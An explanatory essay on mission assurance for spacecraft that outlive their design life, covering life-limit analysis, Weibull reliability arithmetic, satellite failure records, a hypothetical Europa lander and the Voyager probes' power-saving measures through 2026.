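# Mission assurance for autonomous systems that outlive their design life

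## Design life, extended missions and what mission assurance promises

Mission assurance is the work of building and maintaining justified confidence that a system will do its job safely. For a spacecraft, most of that work happens before launch, because repairs are rarely possible afterwards. Engineers write down what the spacecraft must do, work out how it could fail, test it, and defend the results in a series of reviews. This work covers a stated period, called the design life, but many spacecraft keep operating for years or decades beyond it. By then the parts have aged, the software has changed, and the operators may never have met the people who built the spacecraft.

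Any argument that a system is safe or reliable depends on design assumptions, which are statements about the system, its surroundings, its use or its operators. Examples are "this motor will turn at most 10,000 times" and "someone will make contact every week." Drift is the growing difference between those assumptions and the system as people now operate it, and it can become large while everything on board still works.

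### How engineers set a design life

The design life is the period for which engineers specify, analyse and test a system to work with a stated confidence. Its length depends on what the system has to do. *Extending Science* (2016), the National Academies' review of how NASA prolongs its science missions, explains that a mission's objectives usually need one to several years of measurements. The length often depends on the target. Many Mars missions, for example, plan for two Earth years because that is about one Martian year.

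Engineers then carry that duration down to the parts list. Under NASA Goddard's *Guideline for Limited-Life Analysis* (2023), every item that wears, ages or runs out gets two numbers. The required life is how long the item must last, counting storage and ground testing as well as flight. The expected life is an estimate of how long it will last, taken from its planned use or from the manufacturer's rating. Dividing one by the other gives the life ratio:

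life ratio = expected life ÷ required life

A part passes if its expected life is at least twice what the mission requires. A lower ratio calls for a risk assessment, followed by either a design change or a written reason for keeping the part. In Goddard's worked examples, a mirror coating good for ten years on a five-year mission passes at 2.0, while a switch good for 190 operations on a mission that needs 100 fails at 1.9. The coating's life is measured in years because it ages with time, and the switch's in operations because it wears with use. Using the switch half as often would therefore double the number of years it lasts, but would not extend the coating's life.

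The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which builds and flies many of NASA's planetary spacecraft, has a similar rule for moving parts. JPL (2025) defines the margin as:

margin (%) = [cycles shown in a life test ÷ (ground-test cycles + planned flight cycles) − 1] × 100

It requires a margin above expected use of 100 per cent for bearings and gears with wet lubrication, and 200 per cent for dry-lubricated parts and parts that wear, such as brush motors. If a joint will make 1,000 movements in ground tests and 9,000 in flight, a test unit of the same design must survive 20,000 movements with wet lubrication or 30,000 with dry. As a guideline, half of those movements happen at normal temperatures, a quarter at the cold extreme and a quarter at the hot one. Engineers then take the unit apart and look for wear and debris.

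JPL does not let operators treat a 100 per cent margin on cycle life as a second design life. The margin is there to give confidence in the original requirement, and operators may draw on it when something goes wrong but not in normal running. A bearing that has run for as many cycles as its life test demonstrated has no margin left, even if it still runs smoothly. Some other margins do become spare capacity. If engineers allowed for a weaker radio link than the spacecraft turns out to have, operators can send data faster from the start.

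### Predictions, warranties and prime missions

NASA (2017) defines reliability as the probability that an item will do its job for a specified interval under stated conditions. If T is the age at which the item fails under those conditions, its reliability over an interval t is R(t) = P(T > t). A design life is a value of t for which engineers have reason to think R(t) is high. A predicted lifetime is an estimate of T, such as the age by which half of such items will have failed, and it can be much longer than the design life. If a machine has a 95 per cent chance of lasting more than five years, we should expect 19 out of 20 such machines to outlive a five-year design life.

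The National Academies committee compared spacecraft with dishwashers, which rarely stop working the day after the warranty expires. The comparison is fair about timing but misleading about nearly everything else. A warranty is a promise to repair or refund, and a manufacturer can set its length partly based on competitors' warranties and the cost of claims. A design life offers no remedy, so the tests and analyses that support it have to be good enough in advance.

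A prime mission is the originally approved period of operation, during which the spacecraft must meet its main objectives. An extended mission is any later period that the agency approves separately. Since 2005, US law has required NASA to weigh every two years the costs and benefits of continuing missions that have passed their planned lifetime. The team running the spacecraft writes a proposal, a panel of peers judges it, and the director of the relevant science division decides. Extensions are normal. In February 2016, 45 of NASA's roughly 60 active science missions were in extended operation.

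People use "prime mission" and "design life" interchangeably because the two are often the same length. As the National Academies committee put it, engineers design a spacecraft to complete its prime mission with a high level of certainty, and the margins they add allow longer use without guaranteeing it. Managers can extend a mission by approving a proposal, but their approval doesn't change what the life tests covered.

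In the table, every planned figure is a prime mission and none is a design life.

| Spacecraft | Prime mission | How long it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 2 (outer planets) | About 4 years, from launch in 1977 to just after Saturn in 1981 | Nearly 40 years by 2016, and still working then |
| Opportunity (Mars rover) | 90 Martian days | About 14 years on the surface |
| Cassini (Saturn orbiter) | 4 years at Saturn | 13 years at Saturn |
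| Mars Global Surveyor (Mars orbiter) | 1 Martian year of mapping, about 2 Earth years | More than 7 years from the start of mapping |
| MAVEN (Mars orbiter) | 1 year | More than 11 years in orbit |
| SAMPEX (Earth satellite) | 3 years | About 12 years with NASA funding, then 8 more without |

The Voyager figures and the dates SAMPEX changed hands come from the National Academies, and the MAVEN figures come from NASA. The other figures are commonly quoted ones that are good enough to show the scale, but anyone using them in a calculation should check them against NASA's mission records.

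A spacecraft's working life can be hard to define. NASA stopped funding SAMPEX in June 2004, but Bowie State University then ran it at no cost to NASA until 2012, so it lasted 12 or 20 years, depending on whether the university's years count. MAVEN's mission was extended five times, according to Astronomy's *NASA fails to reestablish contact, decommissions MAVEN* (2026), and then ended abruptly. On 6 December 2025 the spacecraft passed behind Mars with every subsystem reporting normally. A fragment of signal recorded afterwards indicated that it was in safe mode, the minimal configuration a spacecraft uses when something goes wrong, and spinning unusually fast. NASA's review board concluded that the batteries had drained and the spacecraft was unrecoverable. Investigators were still looking for the root cause when NASA announced the end of the mission in June 2026.

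### What the assurance work covers

NASA decides early how much assurance a robotic mission needs by placing it in one of four classes, from A, with the lowest tolerance for risk, to D, with the highest. Under the current rule (NASA, 2024), a planned primary mission of more than five years points towards class A, three to five years towards B, one to three towards C and less than one towards D. Priority, complexity and cost also count, so a ten-year mission can end up in class C and a two-month mission in class A. The rule defines a project's life-cycle cost to include prime operations and disposal but not extended operations, so neither the budget nor the risk class accounts for extended operations from the first year of planning.

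The class determines how thoroughly a project must do the rest. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work from the bottom up, asking how each piece of equipment could fail and tracing what each failure would do to the whole system. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works down to everything that could cause it. Other analyses check the electrical stress on each electronic part, or predict how often small particles will strike the spacecraft on a given mission profile. The results can depend on the mission's duration; for example, a spacecraft that stays out twice as long in the same place should take about twice as many hits.

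Engineers then test the hardware in conditions as close to flight as they can manage on the ground. This evidence, too, covers the hardware only up to the end of its required service. NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) set the power margin at launch at 5 per cent of what the power system should still deliver at end of life. JPL wants critical actuators to have at least twice the force they need, also at end of life. Engineers test the actuator when it is new and support the end-of-life figure with further tests, analysis, or both. In such rules, "end of life" means the condition engineers calculate the hardware will be in when its required service finishes. An actuator that is still moving years later may be in a condition the original calculation never covered.

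The project presents its evidence at the milestone reviews and confirms at the readiness reviews that the remaining risks are acceptable. Little of this is reviewed again after launch. When JPL revises its design rules, a mission already in operation has to be checked only against the changes that concern operations. There are partial exceptions. NASA's reliability standard describes failure analysis as something to update during operations as well as design, and NASA Goddard expects operators to log how much life each limited-life item has used. Goddard presents limited-life analysis as a way to extend missions "with some confidence" that hardware will not simply wear out. This modest claim is probably right, because a count of cycles can show that a motor has life left but cannot reveal a software error or a gap in the operators' knowledge.

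### Kinds of autonomy

The software that lets a spacecraft act without waiting for people comes in several kinds, and they go out of date in different ways.

The simplest is the timed command sequence, a script that people write on the ground and the spacecraft follows. On Mars, according to Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, planners write sequences with hundreds of commands and thousands of arguments, a team reviews every new or changed sequence command by command, and the rover follows the script exactly. Planners settle the detailed activities only one to three Martian days ahead, so reviewers may catch a wrong assumption about the rover at the next review.

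Fault protection consists of onboard rules that detect a problem and respond without waiting for operators. A typical rule monitors a measurement, such as battery voltage, and acts if it stays past a threshold for long enough. A serious fault puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal, stable configuration in which it waits for help. JPL requires a spacecraft in safe mode to be able to receive commands and send at least a bare radio signal, and says it should typically be able to last 14 days without help. NASA Goddard adds that safe mode should use as little hardware as possible and should not depend on whatever has just failed. The rules can stay on board for the whole mission, but JPL expects operators to adjust the thresholds as they learn how the spacecraft behaves, because a limit set for a new battery may no longer be suitable as the battery ages.

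Onboard planning software takes goals from people, chooses and orders the actions, and revises the plan as conditions change. It has spent little time controlling deep-space missions. Remote Agent, an early example, ran the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for two periods totaling about 48 hours. The Curiosity rover can pick out interesting rocks and observe them by itself, but people on Earth still make the plans. A planner needs a model of its own machine that covers how much energy each task takes, how long it lasts, and what has to happen first. Each entry in that model is a design assumption that the planner will keep using until somebody corrects it.

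A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An example is an image classifier trained on thousands of labelled pictures to tell firm ground from loose sand. Reviewers cannot check such a component line by line, as they check a command sequence, so they have to rely on tests and on the assumption that the data it receives in operation will resemble its training data. A single machine may use a learned classifier to feed a planner, with fault protection monitoring both.

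### A lander that has not flown

No lander has flown to Europa, Jupiter's icy moon, but NASA began a preliminary study of one in early 2016 after a directive from Congress, according to JPL's *NASA Receives Science Report on Europa Lander Concept*. The lander would dig at least 10 centimetres into the ice and search the samples for signs of life. Wagner and colleagues designed their planning software for this lander because it would have to operate largely without help from Earth. Signals take about 45 minutes to arrive, and Europa's orbit cuts off contact for 42 hours out of every 84. The concept has no funding as a flight mission, and in 2022 the US planetary science community's decadal survey recommended adapting it for Saturn's moon Enceladus instead, according to R&D World.

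This design's battery cannot recharge, and Wagner and colleagues give it no more than 30 days on the surface. An earlier version, in Caltech's *Europa Lander Mission Concept Update* (2017), had a 45-kilowatt-hour battery for a mission of 20 days or more. That averages about 94 watts over 20 days, or 62 over 30. Operators could extend the mission only by doing less each day, while Jupiter's radiation continued to damage the electronics. Opportunity could operate for as long as its solar panels kept it charged, so a lander running on a single charge could never have matched its record, however well it was built.

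Suppose a hypothetical Europa lander with a long-lasting power source was specified for five years and is still working after thirteen. Its builders followed JPL's rule for moving parts, its joints have moved at the planned rate throughout, and ground testing used up very little of their life. For a wet-lubricated bearing with the minimum margin, the life test covered the equivalent of ten years of use, so the bearing is now three years beyond what its makers tested. The test for a dry-lubricated joint beside it covered the equivalent of fifteen years, so that joint has two years left before it passes its tested life.

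## Why machines outlast their specifications

The hypothetical Europa lander's thirteen years of work are mostly unsurprising, even though it was designed for five. A promise of five years with high confidence has to hold for unlucky machines as well as typical ones, so the typical machine must last much longer than five years. Counting bearing cycles shows how far the lander's tests reached, but not whether its long life is surprising.

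### The arithmetic of a confident promise

Reliability engineers often describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, which Waloddi Weibull devised for studies of the strength and fatigue of materials. It gives the chance that a machine is still working at age t as

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

The characteristic life, η, is the age by which about 63 per cent of such machines have failed. The shape, β, determines how the hazard rate changes with age. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival so far. *Statistical Reliability Analysis of Satellites by Mass Category* (Dubos, Castet and Saleh, 2009) describes three cases. If β is below 1, the hazard rate falls with age, as happens when badly made machines fail soon after launch. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, it rises, which is called wear-out.

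Suppose the lander had to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years, so that R(5) = 0.95. This fixes one point on the curve but does not determine its shape. If β = 1, η is about 97 years. If β = 3, the hazard rate grows with the square of age and η is only about 13.5 years.

| | Constant hazard (β = 1) | Wear-out (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting 5 years | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median life | About 68 years | About 12 years |
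| Chance of lasting more than 13 years | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Chance of failing in year 14, after surviving 13 | 1% | 20% |
| Median life remaining at age 13 | About 68 years | About 2.7 years |

Lasting thirteen years would therefore be unremarkable. Nearly nine in ten landers would do so under a constant hazard rate, and four in ten would still do so with fairly steep wear-out.

The formula also works for other machines, because only the ratio of age to design life matters. If p is the chance of lasting one design life, the chance of lasting k design lives is p^(k^β). At age thirteen, the lander has lasted 2.6 design lives.

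### The odds for year fourteen

Operators deciding whether to rely on the lander for another year need a conditional probability:

chance of failing in year 14, given survival to 13 = 1 − R(14)/R(13)

With β = 1, a lander that has survived 13 years has about a 1 per cent chance of failing in the 14th, as in every other year. With β = 3, R(13) is 0.406 and R(14) is 0.324, so the chance is about 20 per cent. The lander with β = 3 had only a 0.04 per cent chance of failing in its first year, so early on the machine that wears out would have looked safer.

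The operators probably don't know β. Say they gave the two curves equal odds at launch. Surviving thirteen years is about twice as likely under a constant hazard rate, so the odds move to roughly 68 to 32 in its favour, and the chance of failure in year fourteen becomes

0.68 × 1% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 7%

Without the evidence of survival, the answer would have been nearly 11 per cent. Long survival is therefore evidence that a machine is durable, but fairly weak evidence. Engineers who knew that the joints wore, and who started at nine to one in favour of wear-out, would still put the chance at about 16 per cent after thirteen good years. A direct measurement, such as a rise in the current a motor draws, could easily change the estimate more than long survival does.

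### What the satellite records show

Earth satellites are the only spacecraft numerous enough to test these curves well. In *Single versus mixture Weibull distributions for nonparametric satellite reliability*, Castet and Saleh analysed 1,584 of them, launched between January 1990 and October 2008. Most had not failed by the end of that period, so averaging the lifetimes would have been misleading. Castet and Saleh instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which lowers the survival estimate at each failure according to how many satellites were still under observation. If one of 500 fails, the estimate is multiplied by 499/500. A satellite that retires in working order leaves the count without lowering the estimate.

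They estimate reliability at 96.9 per cent after one year in orbit and 96.4 per cent after two. So about three satellites in a hundred failed in the first year, but only about one in two hundred of the rest failed in the second. Neither of the lander's curves shows this fall in the failure rate.

The hazard rate of some satellites later rises again. *Comparative Reliability of GEO, LEO, and MEO Satellites* (Hiriart, Castet and colleagues, 2009) splits much the same data by orbit. In low orbit, 3 per cent of satellites failed in the first year. In geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, only 1.3 per cent did, but the share still working fell from 97.5 to 92.5 per cent between years six and twelve. Dubos and colleagues found a similar split by mass. Satellites under 500 kilograms did worst at first, and those over 2,500 kilograms did worst after about nine years.

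A single Weibull curve cannot model a hazard rate that falls and then rises, so fitting one to such data can hide the ageing. For the heaviest satellites, the best single fit by Dubos and colleagues has a β of 0.68, which means a falling hazard rate, although the observed reliability drops more steeply after about seven years. Their fit for small satellites describes the first fifteen years tolerably well but is useless beyond them, since it implies a median life of nearly 7,000 years.

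The sum of two Weibull curves works better. In the fit by Hiriart and colleagues for geosynchronous satellites, about 5 per cent of the fleet wears out at around ten years, while the other 95 per cent has a falling hazard rate. By year thirteen nearly all of the weak group has failed, and the fitted chance of a survivor failing in the following year is only about 0.2 per cent. The risk is this low because the fragile satellites have dropped out, not because any satellite has become sturdier with age.

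That 0.2 per cent is almost certainly too optimistic. It comes from 22 failures among 495 satellites, and few satellites stay in service long enough to show the effects of ageing. According to *Satellite Anomalies & Failures*, a page from the satellite data vendor Seradata, owners usually retire geosynchronous satellites at or soon after their typical minimum design life of 15 years. Reliability is already declining by years 14 and 15.

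Spacecraft that leave Earth orbit are fewer and more varied than those that stay, so it helps to divide each lifetime by the design life before comparing them. *Reliability analysis of deep space satellites launched 1991–2020* (Grile and Bettinger, 2024) does this and reports a "relatively high chance" of reaching the design life, even though the raw lifetimes show many early failures. This supports the 95 per cent in the first step of the lander's arithmetic more than it supports any claim about year thirteen. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles* (Grile, Wagenblast and Bettinger, 2025) covers 1958 to 2022 and also reports early failures overall, with wear-out in some subsets and reliability improving over time.

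Earth satellites may not share that improvement. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Earth-Orbiting Satellites Operating from 1991 to 2020* (Grile, Bettinger and Schubert Kabban, 2025) found that satellites launched from 2011 to 2020 did worst of the three decades, with many early or failed re-entries. But a 2023 conference paper on the same launch years, *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020*, found that reliability generally rose. The difference must come from the data, the definition of failure or the method. This disagreement is a good reason not to assume that a newer satellite will last longer.

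*Lifetimes and Reliabilities of Goddard Space Flight Center Spacecraft* (Thomas, 2024), from NASA, provides the most direct comparison of spacecraft lifetimes with requirements. It covers 50 missions launched since 2000, one of which was lost at launch. Excluding a 90-day demonstration, the completed missions lasted 2.3 to 16.4 times as long as required. Of the 36 spacecraft still working in July 2024, 23 had passed their required lifetime and 13 had not been operating long enough to reach it.

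Thomas fitted a Weibull curve with a β of 4.6 and a characteristic life of 7,820 days, or about 21 years. For a spacecraft that has survived thirteen years, this gives about a 4 per cent chance of failing in the fourteenth, which is between the two estimates for the lander. But the fit rests on only four spacecraft whose service ended because equipment aged or failed. Thomas also writes that well-designed spacecraft do not show wear-out over useful timespans, apart from fuel and items with inherently limited lives. A β of 4.6 suggests that they do wear out, but four cases are too few to settle the question.

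Two of those four, the weather satellites NOAA-16 and NOAA-17, lost their solar-array power circuits after 13.7 and 10.8 years. Engineers knew that the design had this long-term weakness and that it would not matter within the two years the satellites had to last. A sound specification can still leave such a flaw for the extended mission.

A spacecraft can also count as surviving in these figures even if its instruments no longer work properly, because Thomas counts only the bus, the part that supplies power, pointing and communications. ICESat is listed as lasting 7.6 years against a three-year requirement, although the first of its lasers failed within three months of launch and its instrument then ran only intermittently. GOES-17 is listed as still operating, although a cooling fault in its main imager sent it into standby after eight months.

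### Why predictions fell so short

Some spacecraft have outlived their formal reliability predictions as well as their requirements. *Designing and Managing for a Reliability of Zero!*, a US Naval Research Laboratory presentation by Purdy and Hurley, gives several cases. Analysts gave the bus of EO-1, an Earth-observing satellite, a 6 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but Thomas records that the satellite ran for 16.4 years before its fuel gave out. WindSat, a weather instrument with a predicted 3 per cent chance of lasting seven years, was still working at seven years. Twenty satellites from the British maker Surrey Satellite Technology averaged 6.4 years to failure, against an average design life of 2.1 years.

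Purdy and Hurley picked EO-1 and WindSat because they had survived, and if enough satellites each have a 6 per cent chance of lasting that long, some will. The Surrey figures are harder to dismiss because they cover twenty satellites launched over two decades. The same pattern appears in *NASA Physics of Failure (PoF) for Reliability* (Lindsey, Dawson and colleagues, 2022), which reports that analysts gave the Solar Dynamics Observatory a 44 per cent chance of completing five years and that it was still working after twelve.

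Many of these predictions drew on MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook of failure rates for electronic parts, which assumes that a part's hazard rate stays constant. The handbook warns readers not to treat its predictions as expected field reliability. *Reliability Prediction for Spacecraft* (Hecht and Hecht, 1985) compared such predictions with more than 2,500 malfunction reports from over 300 satellites. The predictions overstated the failure rate at least twofold, and the excess grew with time in orbit.

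Hecht and Hecht found that the hazard rate fell with age, and traced this mostly to failures caused by design and by the environment. A satellite that has survived its environment so far will fail from it only when it meets worse conditions than before, which becomes less likely each year. If every year's worst radiation storm is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that year n brings the worst one yet is 1/n, or one in two in the second year and one in fourteen in the fourteenth. This argument assumes that the satellite is as strong as it was at launch, but ageing may have weakened it.

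Shockey (1981), in *A Study of the Longevity and Operational Reliability of Goddard Spacecraft*, found a rising hazard rate instead. For missions launched from 1970 to 1980, it was 0.06 a year in the first two years, 0.19 in years three and four, and 0.27 in years five and six. Hecht and Hecht counted malfunctions, most of which a satellite survives, while Shockey counted the end of useful life, which could come from accumulated damage, a loss of funding or the arrival of a better satellite. Shockey pointed out that parts can fail less often over time while damage to the whole spacecraft keeps adding up. The lander's operators could see fewer fault reports every year even as the lander gets closer to the fault that ends its mission.

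### The machines that died young

Some spacecraft fail well before the end of their design life. *A Study of On-Orbit Spacecraft Failures* (Tafazoli, 2007) covers 156 failures on 129 spacecraft over 25 years. In Purdy and Hurley's breakdown of these failures by age, 41 per cent came in the first year, 17 per cent in the next two years, 20 per cent between years three and five, 16 per cent between five and eight, and 6 per cent later.

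The 41 per cent is a share of the failures, about 64 of them, in a period when more than 4,000 spacecraft were launched, so it is not the chance that a new satellite will fail. The small share after year eight doesn't prove that old satellites are safe, because far fewer satellites were left to fail. Still, the fall from 41 per cent in the first year to about 8 per cent a year in the next two is too steep for a shrinking fleet to explain, and it agrees with Castet and Saleh's findings.

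Purdy and Hurley also list about two dozen "high reliability" satellites that had failures between 1999 and 2003. Satellites of this class typically had a predicted reliability above 95 per cent at five years, yet they report that most of those on the list had their lives cut to about five years or less. They put the chance of this, if the predictions were right, at 6 × 10⁻³⁰ per cent. That figure matches 0.05²⁴, the chance that 24 satellites chosen in advance would all fail, but Purdy and Hurley chose theirs after the failures. In a fleet of 480 satellites with 95 per cent reliability at five years, 24 would be expected to fail by then. Their list also appears to include the relay satellites TDRS-8 and TDRS-9. By Thomas's count, TDRS-9 lasted nearly 21 years and TDRS-8 was still working at 24.

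Their broader complaint about predictions is better supported. The calculations cover electronic parts, solder joints, connectors and moving parts such as bearings, but leave out design mistakes, software faults, bad workmanship and operator error. In a 1970s sample of 42 Goddard spacecraft, Shockey found that four failed within a year, all because of design weaknesses. Every spacecraft that lasted less than two years was the first or second of its series.

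Small satellites have fared much worse. *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates*, a NASA report, found that 24.2 per cent of those launched between 2000 and 2016 failed completely and another 11 per cent failed in part, excluding launch failures. The calculation for the lander assumes that it really has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years. A team that specifies the same figure but skips the testing cannot infer a long typical life from it.

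### Spares and workarounds

Spare equipment makes a machine last longer and changes how it ages. Suppose the lander needs one radio but carries two identical ones, both switched on, and each fails at a constant rate, independently of the other. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one radio lasts five years, each needs only about a 78 per cent chance of lasting that long.

The lander then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of losing both radios in its first year. If it is still in contact after thirteen years and nobody has checked the spare, the chance of losing contact in year fourteen is about 3.3 per cent. Neither radio wears out, but the risk has risen because one may already have failed. The chance is still 0.2 per cent if a check shows that both radios work, and about 5 per cent if it shows that one has failed.

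Operators should care more about a machine's remaining reserves than its age. Lindsey and colleagues note that Aqua, an Earth satellite with a predicted 13 to 14 per cent chance of reaching six years, was still using its primary equipment at twenty. Thomas's 2024 list also counted MAVEN as a working spacecraft, but it recorded the failure of two inertial measurement units, which sense rotation, in 2017 and 2022.

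A spare does much less against a design error, since an identical copy contains the same error. *Improving CubeSat reliability* (Bouwmeester, Menicucci and Gill, 2022) compared spending a limited budget on better testing with spending it on duplicate subsystems for CubeSats, small satellites built from ten-centimetre cubes. In the data it used, 71 of 178 CubeSats had failed, many of them early. The simulations favoured better testing.

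Operators can extend a machine's life by working around failures. When the DSCOVR satellite lost its inertial unit in 2019, a software patch let it point using only its star tracker, a camera that finds direction from the stars. Shockey describes a low-cost satellite called HCMM whose battery developed short circuits within months, and only an exceptional effort on the ground kept it in service. In such cases the lifetime depends partly on the team, so a forecast for the next year has to assume the team will still be there, even though extended missions often face budget cuts.

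### Kinder conditions and short missions

Designers who don't know how harsh an environment will be have to assume something near the worst. When it turns out milder, the unused protection helps the machine last longer. Cassini's engineers expected Saturn's radiation to destroy some memory modules every year. The spacecraft lost one in the almost 17 years after launch, according to its programme manager, Earl Maize (Koerth-Baker, 2014, *Cassini revisited*). By about two years into the Saturn tour, the team could see that Cassini would last much longer than planned.

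Opportunity's luck was less dependable. Its planners expected dust to build up on the solar panels and gradually reduce the rover's power, which was one reason for the short prime mission. Instead, gusts of wind kept clearing the panels for fourteen years, though operators had no control over when the gusts came. In June 2018 a planet-wide dust storm blocked the sunlight. The rover last made contact on 10 June, and NASA stopped trying to reach it in February 2019.

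Opportunity lasted about 57 times its 90-day prime mission. If those 90 days were a design life with 95 per cent confidence, even a constant hazard rate would give only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. For EO-1, which lasted 16.4 times its one-year requirement, the same calculation gives 43 per cent, and wear-out with a β of 3 gives practically zero. Designing for high confidence is enough to explain survival to two or three design lives. For much larger multiples, it is more likely that the specified period was very short compared with what the hardware could do.

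Thomas's list supports this. TDRS-8, the longest-lived spacecraft in it, had worked for 24 years, only 2.2 times its required 11. But EO-1 lasted 16 years, more than 15 times its required life.

Agencies have sound reasons to require only a short life. The National Academies committee argued that a longer required life would raise the cost of development, integration and testing, and might oblige NASA to add scientific goals to fill the time. Scientists also choose better goals for the later years once they have seen the first results. Cassini's original plan had three or four passes of Saturn's moon Enceladus, and the discovery of geysers there helped win funding for many more.

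Short missions are also easier to fund. Carolyn Porco, who led Cassini's imaging team, told Koerth-Baker that it is often easier to get money for a four-year mission and then extend it to thirteen years than to get money for all thirteen at the start. She called this "the ploy". Maize, an engineer, said that designers do not plan for extensions. Both can be right, because engineers can work honestly to a four-year requirement that managers chose partly for its price. The National Academies committee acknowledged the criticism that this practice makes missions look cheaper than they will be, but judged the practice reasonable, noting that NASA's five-year budget projections include money for extensions.

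### Survivors in the record

Claims of long lifetimes are often based on machines that are still running. Lindsey and colleagues report an average life of 14.8 years for a group of missions, 8.9 years beyond their design lives. Their chart covers only spacecraft operating in January 2021, so it excludes any that failed early. The average also understates how long those spacecraft will eventually last, since all of them were still operating. Builders therefore can't use it to predict how long a new spacecraft will last.

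The fairer method is to choose the group at launch and follow every member, as Thomas did with Goddard's missions. Opportunity's twin, Spirit, landed three weeks earlier with the same prime mission. Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and stopped communicating in 2010, after six years. The long lives of both rovers are better evidence for the design than Opportunity's record alone, although wind had cleaned Spirit's panels too.

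## How power, parts and safety margins run down

When a machine works long past its design life, consumables such as propellant or radioisotope power usually decline at a predictable rate. Moving parts and sensors wear with use, some much faster than others of the same make. Spares also run out, often with no outward sign.

All of this has happened to the two Voyager probes since they left Earth in 1977. They are also very hard to help. Voyager 1 is now about 26 billion kilometres away, so a radio signal takes 24 hours each way.

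### The power budget

Each Voyager runs on radioisotope thermoelectric generators, which convert heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. The generators produced 470 watts just after launch, according to *NASAs twin Voyager spacecraft are very low on power* (2026). Voyager 1 now uses a little over 200 watts, according to Universe Today's *'Big Bang' Fix Puts Voyager Across the 'One Light-Day' Mark*. NASA (2026) puts the current loss at about 4 watts a year. The average loss since launch must have been higher, at roughly 5.4 watts a year, because losing 4 watts a year for 49 years would have left 274 watts.

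Half of the plutonium decays in just under 88 years. If nothing else had changed, the generators would now produce

470 × 0.5^(49/87.7) ≈ 319 watts

The spacecraft has lost the other 110 watts or so because the thermocouples, which turn the heat into electricity, work less well as they age and as the plutonium cools. So even the spacecraft's most predictable decline is partly due to wear.

Decay and ageing together have cut the output by about 1.7 per cent a year. Suppose the hypothetical Europa lander had a generator that declined at the same rate, and its builders followed NASA Goddard's rule of keeping 5 per cent of the end-of-life power in reserve. That margin would last only three years beyond the five-year design life. To still be working after thirteen years, the lander would need to have cut its planned load by about 8 per cent.

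### Cutting the load without freezing the fuel

Voyager's operators cannot add power, so they switch equipment off. At the present rate of loss, every 4 watts they save keeps a spacecraft running for about another year.

Nearly all the electricity a spacecraft uses ends up as heat, and the Voyagers need that heat to keep their fuel lines from freezing. The lines feed small thrusters that keep each probe's antenna pointed at Earth. If the lines froze, the probe would drift out of contact for good. Scientific American's *NASA’s Voyager 2 survives daring ‘big bang’ maneuver* reports that the coldest parts of the lines have no temperature sensors, because freezing was never a concern on the original mission. Engineers have to estimate the temperatures there.

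A simple model shows how little room they have. If a section of the spacecraft loses heat only by radiating it into space, its absolute temperature varies with the fourth root of the heat it receives:

new temperature = old temperature × (new heat ÷ old heat)^(1/4)

Hydrazine fuel freezes at about 2 °C. A fuel line at 7 °C would settle at about 3 °C with 5 per cent less heat, and just below zero with 10 per cent less. Where the heat goes also matters, because a heater at the far end of the spacecraft may not warm a cold fuel line.

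About 41 years after launch, the Voyager team began switching off equipment the probes didn't need to keep flying, including heaters for some of the science instruments. NASA says the team was surprised that those instruments kept working at temperatures lower than any they had been tested at. The discovery was useful, but it didn't guarantee that the instruments would still work if they got a few degrees colder.

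After shutting off heaters, the team shut off instruments. The science and engineering teams had agreed years earlier on the order for shutting off parts of the spacecraft, so nobody had to choose between experiments during an emergency. In early 2025, Scientific American reported that, according to project manager Suzanne Dodd, the team would probably have had only a few months before declaring the end of the mission if it had not switched off one instrument on each probe.

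| Date | Spacecraft | What the team did | What it expected to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2019 | Both | Switched off remaining non-critical systems, including some instrument heaters | More time with the instruments on |
| Early 2023 | Voyager 2 | Began using power reserved for a voltage safety circuit | No instrument switched off until 2026 |
| 2024 | Voyager 2 | Switched off one instrument | More time for the other four |
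| Early 2025 | Both | Switched off one instrument on each | Avoiding the end of the mission within months |
| April 2026 | Voyager 1 | Switched off its charged-particle instrument | About a year |
| July 2026 | Voyager 2 | Swapped three devices for lower-power ones | At least a year |
| September 2026 | Voyager 1 | Made the same swap | No further instrument loss before summer 2027 |

Voyager 2 now has three working instruments and Voyager 1 has two.

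### The Big Bang

The team calls the swaps in the last two rows the Big Bang. Engineers worked them out in late 2025 and early 2026, while the only antenna able to send commands to Voyager 2 was out of service. According to Strickland's *‘Big Bang fix’ could be buying more time for the farthest spacecraft*, the team would switch off two heaters and a digital tape recorder that was running only for its warmth. It would replace them with two other heaters and a piece of propulsion equipment, which together drew less power and still warmed the right places.

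According to NASA JPL, the team had to make all three changes at once because only the full set both saved power and spread the heat properly. Making them in stages would have been dangerous, because switching on the new devices first would have added to the load on a spacecraft with almost no power to spare, and switching off the old ones first would have let the fuel lines cool.

Voyager 2 went first because it had slightly more power and was closer to Earth. On 13 May 2026 the team tested whether the swap would draw more power than expected, and the readings were close to predictions. In another test, finished in June, the team checked that nothing would get too cold. They made the swap on 9 July.

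Voyager 2's safe mode still listed the old devices as equipment to keep running, so an unrelated fault could have brought back the heavier load. Engineers updated the onboard software so that safe mode would use the new devices instead.

They then repeated the process on Voyager 1, with a power test at the end of July, a heat test planned for late August and the swap in early September. They didn't assume that one probe's results would hold for the other. Kareem Badaruddin, the mission manager, told Strickland that the two spacecraft behave differently in some respects despite having the same design.

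The swap cut demand by nearly 10 watts, according to Scientific American, which should offset about two and a half years of decline at 4 watts a year. NASA's estimate for Voyager 2 is shorter. It said the probe would otherwise have lost another instrument before the end of 2026, and that the savings should keep all three running for at least an extra year. For Voyager 1, the published dates show no clear gain. NASA JPL had expected to switch off another instrument "as early as summer 2027" without the swap, and NASA now expects both probes to keep their instruments until at least that summer.

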